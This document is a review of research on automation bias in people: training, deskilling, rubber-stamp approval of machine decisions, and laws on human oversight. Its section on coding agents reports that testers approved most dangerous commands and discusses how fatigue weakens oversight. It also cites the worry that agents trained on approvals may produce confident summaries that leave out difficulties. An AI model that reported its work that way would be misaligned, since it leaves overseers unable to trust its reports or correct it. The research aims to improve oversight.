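Beck and colleagues offered half their workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no measurable effect on their accuracy or on the errors they missed. An average worker could expect to gain only 7.5 pence, on top of £1.95 for the task, and someone who expected to finish in the middle had little reason to try harder. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may already have been doing their best. A bonus did reduce overreliance in the experiments by Vasconcelos and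 colleagues.

People respond to stakes when they have all the information in front of them. In Skitka's written scenarios, the students tended to stop the car only if they were in a safe neighbourhood, and they were more inclined to shut down the reactor when a mistake could release radioactivity. These responses are sensible, but higher stakes might not make people look for evidence they would otherwise miss.

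Accountability could give people a reason to check the aid, but the results conflict. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found no significant effect from telling airline pilots that they would have to answer for their performance. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that students made fewer errors with the aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for other parts of the task, such as how fast they responded.

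Accountability may direct people's effort towards whatever they expect to be judged on. Doctors may check more carefully if their hospital asks them to justify their diagnoses, and less carefully if it asks them to justify their waiting times. Pilots might respond less than students to added accountability because their profession already holds them responsible for every flight.

A smaller experiment also found that accountability helped. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were accountable for their performance. The four conditions averaged 13 students each, so this is weak evidence on its own.

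### How to settle the conflicts

The effect of effort has the best support, because Vasconcelos and colleagues and Beck and colleagues both varied effort deliberately, but the finding about the effort of correcting an error comes from one experiment. The link between liking AI and missing its errors has appeared in more than one study, but not in the West Point comparison. Nobody has shown that changing people's attitudes would change how well they check.

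To find out when expertise helps, researchers could have beginners and experts do the same work with and without an aid. People would be able to spot some of the aid's errors from material that everyone has to read, and others only by opening a separate document. If expertise helps people recognise errors but does not make them more likely to open the document, experts should get a smaller share of the answers they know without the aid wrong with it than beginners do when the errors are visible, but not when they are hidden.

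An experiment on time pressure could separately vary how long people have to form their own answer and how long they have to check the aid's answer. It should also include both a reliable and an unreliable aid, because people who follow advice more often do better with the reliable aid and worse with the unreliable one.

The invoice study described earlier would test the effect of stakes, because some errors cost far more than others. If researchers also made half the clerks justify their decisions afterwards, the study would test the effect of accountability too.

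## Do training and experience reduce it, and for how long?

Practice with an aid's failures can sharply reduce the kind of error practised, at least for the next few hours. Warnings help somewhat, and general lessons about AI have mixed effects. The attention view predicts that telling people about failures will help little and that showing them failures will help more. The rational-reliance view predicts that accurate feedback will lead people to match their reliance to how good the aid is.

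### Telling people that the aid can fail

Warnings work better than the attention view suggests, at least against errors of commission. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people look at pictures of tissue and decide whether each patient had an invented disease. Participants applied a simple rule, such as "more dark cells than light cells means disease". A simulated AI labelled each picture and made the same kind of mistake throughout.

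In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told others that it was right 80% of the time, and gave the rest no figure. Emphasising the errors did more to stop students following wrong labels than emphasising the accuracy, even though the two messages contain the same information. However, Vicente and Matute cite experiments by Kim and Song in which either figure made people less willing to accept an AI's recommendations, and the wording made no difference.

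A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in the last experiment, people given both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone. The task was easy enough that people hardly needed an aid, so the AI's help could do little to make up for its mistakes.

There is less evidence that telling people about automation bias reduces errors of omission. In the student flight experiment with pairs, explaining both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed, but not the number of events they missed.

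### Practising with failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people that an aid could fail with giving them the same warning and letting them experience failures in training. The study used an earlier version of the life-support simulation described above, in which an aid raises an alarm when a fault occurs and then diagnoses it. All the students learned to find faults by hand on one day. On another day they trained with the aid, and the researchers told them that it could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults during this training, and the researchers made sure they found out.

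The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. Later it missed another and gave one wrong diagnosis.

| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| **Overlooked the first fault the aid missed** | 80% | 18% |
| **Overlooked the second fault the aid missed** | 22% | 18% |
| **Followed the wrong diagnosis** | About 74% | About 74% |

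Practice greatly reduced omission errors at the first missed fault. By the second, the difference had almost disappeared, probably because the students without practice had learned from the first. The results come from only 23 people, and every group was warned, so the experiment cannot show that the warning was useless.

The practice taught students to doubt the aid when it raised no alarm, but it did not make them less likely to follow its wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same Berlin group that had the opposite result. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm.

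This fits the attention view's prediction that seeing failures matters, but it fits the rational-reliance view at least as well. A student who has seen an alarm miss two faults in ten has good evidence about the alarm's reliability but none about that of the diagnoses. Trainees therefore need to practise with every kind of failure that matters in their job.

Realistic practice is hard to arrange with a good aid. The aid fails so rarely that trainers have to plant failures, and trainees may then conclude that it is less reliable than it is. The students who had practised with faults that the aid missed looked at about a third more readings per minute when nothing seemed wrong. This extra checking is worth the effort if an alarm misses one fault in five, but may not be if it misses one in 200.

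### General lessons about AI

Many schools and employers teach AI literacy, meaning how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them critically. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One was a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The other also explained how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, and took about four minutes to read. The pupils then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

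| | Accepted right suggestions | Accepted wrong suggestions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brief introduction** | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| **Full text** | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |

The text probably made pupils accept fewer correct suggestions, but the fall in how many wrong ones they accepted could easily be due to chance. It seems to have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them any better at spotting its errors. If the aid were right 90% of the time, the same behaviour would cut the share of suggestions that pupils handled correctly from about 77% to 62%.

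Other short texts have done better in experiments cited by Puppart and Aru. In Chiang and Yin (2021), a note that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. In Morrill and Noetel (2023), a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Chiang and Yin's note described when to be suspicious, which is more useful than knowing that an aid sometimes fails.

Longer lessons with practice may also help. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned why language models make mistakes, then practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

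Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who did not. They also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts (74.4% against 79.2%), but that difference could be due to chance. When they accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. They were better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

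This result is more encouraging than the Estonian one, but the design is weaker. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Pupils in the workshop group had to attend twice to be counted and the others only once, so the 76 who remained may have been more diligent than the 40 in the comparison group.

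This kind of training cannot prevent some errors. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In each of four tasks, sixty adults ranked items by their usefulness for survival, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking. Between the second and third tasks, everyone watched a video about AI and its tendency to agree. Half then learned general tips for writing prompts, and the other half learned to keep their own assumptions out of their prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence.

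The specific training did not improve people's final rankings. GPT-4o kept recommending items that users had wrongly chosen, although it became less likely to put them in exactly the same position as the user had. A second opinion from an aid gives users little protection if the aid bases it on their own answer. Changing the model is an easier way to fix this than training users.

Questionnaires are a poor substitute for such tests. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment on persuasion, people who played the part of a language model being trained rated their AI literacy higher than a control group did, but trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The Pakistani doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of AI training, but wrong advice still seems to have misled them.

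### How long does training last?

The longest gap between training and testing in these experiments was two days, at the French school. Bahner and colleagues trained and tested their students with the aid on the same day, and the Estonian pupils began the puzzles straight after reading. These gaps are too short to show much about how long training would help a nurse or pilot who takes a course once a year.

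Measuring the effect over a longer period is harder than retesting the same people, because a planted error can itself train whoever notices it, as the first missed fault seems to have done in the life-support simulation. Researchers would therefore need different people for each delay. If training cuts the share of people who miss an error from 50% to 30%, detecting this reliably takes about 93 trained and 93 untrained people. Testing separate groups after a week, three months and a year would take about 560 people, which is feasible for an airline or a large hospital group.

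### Learning from everyday use

Most people learn about an aid by using it, and one failure lowers their trust more than one success raises it. In the life-support simulation, students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from one wrong one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that trust was still clearly lower after five correct diagnoses. They also found that a second failure at the end of the session reduced trust again, but by less than the first.

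Twenty correct diagnoses took those students about two hours. A doctor who approves 60 recommendations an hour would see 20 correct ones in 20 minutes, so if trust depends on the number of successes, it could recover within a morning. The students kept checking carefully after their distrust had faded, but nobody knows whether they would have continued for months.

Studies that last longer than a day have mostly measured things other than overreliance. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent and useful people found the model, and in how close they felt to it, came more from repeated use than from whether it knew personal details about them. The researchers tested overreliance only once, after the fifth day, by seeing whether people would accept impossible suggestions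 for using a household object, so the test cannot show whether people became more or less reliant during the week.

In the four-week study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged misinformation much better while an AI was helping them, but they did not keep the improvement. Their accuracy on items they judged alone after the AI's help fell by 7.7 percentage points from one session to the next, compared with 3.5 points on items they judged before it. Tiredness may explain part of the steeper fall, since the items judged after the help came late in each session. The result is still evidence against the idea that people learn to do a task well by watching a good aid do it.

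### What remains when the aid is gone

People can also learn an aid's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used the same kind of tissue pictures as their later work on warnings. The AI was right on 50 of 60 pictures but always wrong on the ten in which the colours were split 40/60 in one direction. Students misjudged an average of 0.69 of these ten pictures without the AI and 2.21 with it, so those with the AI gave about 16% fewer right answers on them.

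In a second experiment, 100 people judged 60 pictures with the AI and then 25 without it, while another 99 worked alone throughout. Those who had used the AI kept making its characteristic mistake after it was removed. In later experiments by the same team, warnings reduced this effect too. The shortcut view does not easily explain the effect, because without the AI there is no answer to copy. It looks more like people had learned the mistake from the AI, although they had been told the correct rule and had practised it.

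Similar effects appear in judgements that have no such rule. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their minds about a third of the time when it disagreed with them, and their own judgements became more biased. Vicente and Matute also describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions, apparently because they had worked out what its predictions were based on. This change may be an improvement if the model is good.

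Skills can also suffer from lack of use. In the final part of the first life-support experiment, students worked without the aid again. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs were no better at keeping the cabin's air within safe limits than they had been at the start, while the other students had improved. All the students kept their ability to diagnose faults, perhaps because they had kept checking the aid's diagnoses.

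The best-known evidence from practice concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out adenomas. It compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

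A fall of six percentage points is large and unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the study compared two periods without randomisation, and it had no similar centres without AI to show what would have happened anyway. The patients, the workload or the time allowed for each examination could have changed over the same winter. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but searched less carefully because they had grown used to the AI pointing out anything suspicious. If so, their detection rate should recover soon after they stop using the AI, whereas a lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

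## Does human approval catch the machine's errors?

Besides training, many organisations require a person to approve the machine's decisions. This catches some errors, but people who approve many similar outputs in a row can let most errors through. In one test, participants approved 86% of the dangerous commands that a coding agent seemed to request. Critics call it rubber-stamping when people approve automated decisions without a review that could change them.

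### How review becomes a formality

Suppose a reviewer spends one minute on each of 400 cases a day, and the aid is wrong in 1% of them. The reviewer sees four errors in six hours and 40 minutes, or one every 100 minutes. By the checking rule described earlier, even if the reviewer catches all four, reading every case is worthwhile only if preventing an error is worth more than about 100 minutes of the reviewer's time.

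Rejecting a case usually takes more work than approving it. Suppose approval takes one click, but a rejection takes ten minutes because the reviewer has to give reasons. A careful reviewer who catches all four errors and wrongly rejects 1% of the other cases makes about eight rejections a day, which adds 80 minutes. A colleague who approves everything avoids this work. A wrong approval may go unnoticed for months, and the colleague can blame the aid for it.

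The reviewer may also have nothing to check the aid's output against. If the screen shows only the aid's summary of a file, careful reading will not reveal a fact the summary omits. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites Wagner and colleagues, who note that people may rubber-stamp a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the case.

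### 1.2 seconds per denial

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, were using an algorithm called PxDx to reject claims without opening the patients' files. Patients then sued. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), which cites ProPublica, alleges that the doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. According to HealthLeaders, the lawsuit alleges that doctors could reject claims in batches of hundreds or thousands. ProPublica reported that one doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

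If doctors signed in batches, they probably did not look at each claim for even 1.2 seconds. The figures do not show how many denials were wrong, and a simple rule might have been right nearly every time. But a doctor who never opened the file had almost no chance of noticing when the rule was wrong.

Cigna called ProPublica's story "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that the lawsuits misunderstood how and when it used PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. On 31 March 2025, a federal judge let part of the case proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care.

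### Requests for permission from coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with these requests switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. They can judge a plan against what they want the program to do, whereas judging a command takes technical knowledge, and the request interrupts other work.

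Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to measure how often people catch dangerous commands. Partway through each session, one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

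The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the check allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the check alone.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who got through more than 50 requests may also have been people who click quickly, so fatigue may not explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. A fair comparison would also count the safe commands the check blocked, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. But even if real users were three times as careful as the testers, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

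Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose between the two and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

### What an approval rate cannot show

A high approval rate alone does not prove that people are rubber-stamping, because they should approve nearly everything from an accurate aid. In the example with 400 cases a day, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Someone who rejected four cases a day at random would also approve 99%, but would catch only about one error every 25 working days.

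*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests other signs that a review is failing. Reviewers may spend less time on each case while approving the same share, disagree less often over time, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. But reviewers also get faster with practice, and they may disagree less because the aid has improved. Time per decision is most useful as a sign when it is too short for anyone to have read the case, as at Cigna.

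The most direct evidence is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Planting forty errors in a month of 8,000 cases would be enough to estimate this share to within about 15 percentage points. A second reviewer could recheck a random sample of approved cases without seeing the first decision, which might reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. But if the aid is wrong 1% of the time, 1,000 approved cases would contain at most about ten errors, too few to distinguish a reviewer who catches a third of errors from one who catches half.

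An investigator should also find out which documents reviewers opened, whether they had the power to overturn a decision, and what happened to those who overturned one. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance.

### When officials overrule the algorithm

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) gives some evidence that officials can catch an algorithm's errors. It studied child-abuse hotline workers who saw an algorithm's risk score for each call. The workers were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Besides seeing the score, they had heard the caller's account.

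Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments in the Netherlands also count against the idea that people obey algorithms automatically. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In the experiment described earlier, members of the public followed advice selectively, when it fitted a stereotype about teachers of Moroccan origin. The researchers did not find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants. They tested them soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

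These results show another weakness of override rates. An official who overrules the algorithm only when its advice contradicts a stereotype will have an override rate that looks healthy, but the overrides will make decisions less fair. The results do not show how many of an algorithm's errors officials would catch, because people might trust a human expert too much as well.

### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

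Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Nobody can test in advance everything an agent might do, so a person has to watch it work. Good oversight takes attention, knowledge of the task and an understanding of what the agent is doing, but people get less practice at the task when an agent does it for them. Lisanne Bainbridge similarly pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators out of practice for the emergencies in which they have to take over.

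They add that the agents may make this worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries that leave out difficulties. Later agents would then produce more work like this, which would make errors harder to notice.

The evidence for fatigue is fairly good, and the decline among Anthropic's testers adds to it. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other uses of AI, and on developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They were not overseeing an agent, and brain connectivity does not measure the ability to spot errors. The fall in detection among Polish colonoscopy doctors is more relevant, but it may also have had other causes.

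Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise documents the rules of thumb that developers use to cope with oversight. These shortcuts can let errors through, but they are not evidence that anyone's abilities have declined, since a developer with too much to read might adopt them on the first day. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that agents may learn from tired users' approvals, which is plausible, but they do not show that this has happened.

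They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt. The second part is weaker, because better agents may also make fewer errors.

An experiment could test whether approving an agent's code weakens programmers' ability to find errors or only tires them. Researchers could randomly assign programmers to spend three months either approving an agent's code or writing their own, give everyone a few days off, and then ask them all to find the same planted errors. If those who had approved the agent's code found fewer, their skills had probably declined or failed to develop as much. If both groups did equally well, breaks and shorter shifts might be enough. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both rest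 and regular practice without AI, and the result would help employers decide which matters more.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing whether doctors can safely review less of an AI's work as evidence about it accumulates. In January 2026 the state launched a pilot in which an AI made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for common drugs, excluding controlled substances. Under the state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

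Utah has since approved others, including one by Legion Health that renews psychiatric drugs. In October it approved one by Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and its summary of the Legion agreement give these conditions for letting the AI prescribe without a doctor's prior approval:

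| Pilot | Condition |
|---|---|
| **Doctronic** | 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, benchmarks met, and the state's approval |
| **Legion** | More than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests |
| **Nolla** | At least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases, each reviewed by two doctors, and no missed "hard stops", such as pregnancy |

Doctronic's agreement lists how often doctors agree with the AI as a benchmark but doesn't specify a rate. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026), the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months and referred the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before approving the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals too cautious. Overall, they disagreed with the AI in about 15% of cases, so they were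 not simply approving everything.

However, the doctors judged the renewals from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might not know about it either, as happened with the assistant in Madrid. Doctors could also reach high agreement most easily by approving renewals without reading them. Under a rule like Legion's, careless reviewing would end the need for their approval sooner. Doctronic's reviewers work for the company that benefits from this.

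Before the first step, Utah would therefore need a sample of cases in which doctors questioned patients themselves and decided without seeing the AI's recommendation. It would also need to know how often two doctors disagree about the same patient. *Regulatory Relief Process* says the office expects companies to publish that comparison. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 2.4% if they catch only half of such errors. To be confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, Utah would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error, and reviewers who catch every such error.

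Before reducing review to a monthly sample, Utah should also know what happened to the patients, including side effects, hospital visits and problems that pharmacists reported. The fair comparison is with ordinary renewals, which, according to Doctronic's proposal, doctors often approve without any contact with the patient. If the AI makes fewer serious errors than doctors do, requiring a doctor's approval may delay treatment without making it safer.

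The last stage can reveal common errors but will usually miss rare ones. If the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in one of them, a random 10% sample will include one about once every ten months. Reviewers could find problems sooner by concentrating on riskier drugs and testing the AI with fictional patients who have a reason not to take the drug.

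## Can the law make human oversight effective?

Laws can require organisations to give reviewers training, authority and evidence to check a machine's output against. But none of the main rules in the EU, Britain, California or Colorado explicitly requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. A company could therefore formally comply with most of these rules even if its reviewers approved almost everything.

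### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on the output.

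Knowing about these errors does little to prevent them. In the experiment with student pairs, students who had just heard them explained still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more accurate systems are harder to supervise because people trust them more, and that Article 14 ignores this. The adopted text mentions overreliance, but calls only for people to be aware of it. The duty to make effective oversight possible is more demanding. A provider whose own tests showed that users kept missing errors would struggle to argue that it had met this duty.

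The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each person accepts 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 9%, but if the second always agrees with the first, both will accept 30%. The true figure is probably in between, because two people are likely to be misled by the same faces. One of the two may be the person operating the system, according to the recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, and false matches can do great harm in these areas.

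Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

The article sets no limit on workload. A recruiter could have excellent training and full authority but too little time to read the applications. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, though the text leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies asked to document oversight tend to point to an organisation chart.

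None of these duties applies yet, so no one can judge the Act by its results. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it delayed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to a table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

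### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

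The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an organisation could have an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but would not reveal how it weighted her data, and said its clients made the actual decisions.

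According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to applicants whose scores were too low. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

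The judgment makes heavy reliance on scores legally important, but agreement between scores and decisions does not prove such reliance. A bank might have refused many of the same applicants based on their bank statements alone. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of what banks did.

The Court was also concerned with a gap that arises when one company calculates the score and another acts on it. It is less clear what the judgment means for a bank that calculates its own scores and has an employee approve each result. That case depends on whether the employee contributes enough that the decision is no longer "solely" automated.

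### Britain, California and Colorado

Under a new test in Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision has counted as solely automated since 5 February 2026 if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act also relaxed the restrictions on such decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

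The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, explains the test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A person has to review each decision before it takes effect, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record what the person did. Consultation on the draft closed on 29 May, and the law firm Hogan Lovells expected a final version in the summer.

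California has privacy regulations and an employment law, SB 947 (2026), which the governor signed on 30 September.

| | UK draft guidance | California privacy rules | California SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the reviewer must know** | The system's logic, limits and risks | How to interpret and use the output | Not specified |
| **What the reviewer must examine** | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information | The data behind the output, or other evidence such as personnel files |
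| **Power to change the decision** | Required | Required | The employer may not use an output that the reviewer finds wrong |
| **When the law applies** | Since 5 February 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 July 2027 |

The privacy rules apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A business whose reviewers pass the test in the table does not have to notify people about the system or offer them an opt-out or an appeal. This gives businesses a reason to provide real review, but also to claim that a formality is real review. Colorado's law, which applies from the same day, removes most of that incentive because it covers systems that guide or assist a decision as well as those that make one, provided the output materially influences the result.

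SB 947 forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate its output, and the employer may not use any output that the person cannot corroborate. But the reviewer may use the same data the system used. If a faulty scanner records a warehouse worker as idle for two hours, a manager who checks the scanner's log will see the same false record.

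The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager half an hour, worth $25, the penalty alone justifies the review only if the chance of having to pay exceeds 5%. Employers also risk punitive damages and legal fees, so the incentive may be stronger. The business group CalChamber objected that the bill's definitions were too broad and its standards undefined, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

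### Does requiring a human do more harm than good?

Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that they fail in two ways. They rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. They also legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can answer its critics by saying that a human makes the final decision.

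There is strong evidence that people in some jobs are poor at detecting problems. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. But the child-abuse hotline workers were less likely to follow an algorithm when its score was wrong, so it would be too sweeping to conclude that people cannot oversee algorithms at all.

Defenders of oversight rules say human review can work if the law also covers system design, staff numbers, staff authority and testing. The rules already cover some of this but are vague about staffing. Many organisations do not seem to meet even basic requirements. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

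Green's point about legitimacy is harder to test because it depends on what an agency would have done without the oversight rule. The rule did harm if it made a flawed system acceptable when the agency would otherwise have abandoned it. But if the agency would have used the system without review, even a reviewer who catches one error in ten does some good.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before the public decides whether to allow its use. Defenders who favour testing want much the same evidence. They disagree mainly about what should happen when there is none. Green would not let the agency go ahead, whereas the AI Act doesn't explicitly make such evidence a condition of use.

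Human review also has a better chance of working when someone has complained. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 loan applicants, 10 of them wrongly. If half of those 10 appeal, but only 5% of the others do, a reviewer would receive about 55 appeals. About 9% of the appeals would concern a wrong refusal, compared with 1% of all refusals. Applicants can also supply facts that the system never had. But half of the wrongly refused applicants in this example would not appeal, so appeals can't replace checking the system itself.

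### Proving that automation bias occurred

Legal scholars have also asked how a regulator could prove that automation bias affected a particular decision. Suppose a recruiter rejects a good candidate whom the software ranked low. The recruiter may have accepted the ranking without reading the application, or may have read it carefully and independently reached the same wrong conclusion.

In the Madrid consultations, doctors' first diagnoses matched the assistant's wrong suggestion 57% of the time when they could see it and 40% when they could not. If seeing a wrong suggestion never kept a doctor from making the same mistake, then seeing it caused about 30% of the matches among doctors who saw it (17 of every 57). Any one of these matching doctors would therefore, more likely than not, have made the same mistake without the suggestion.

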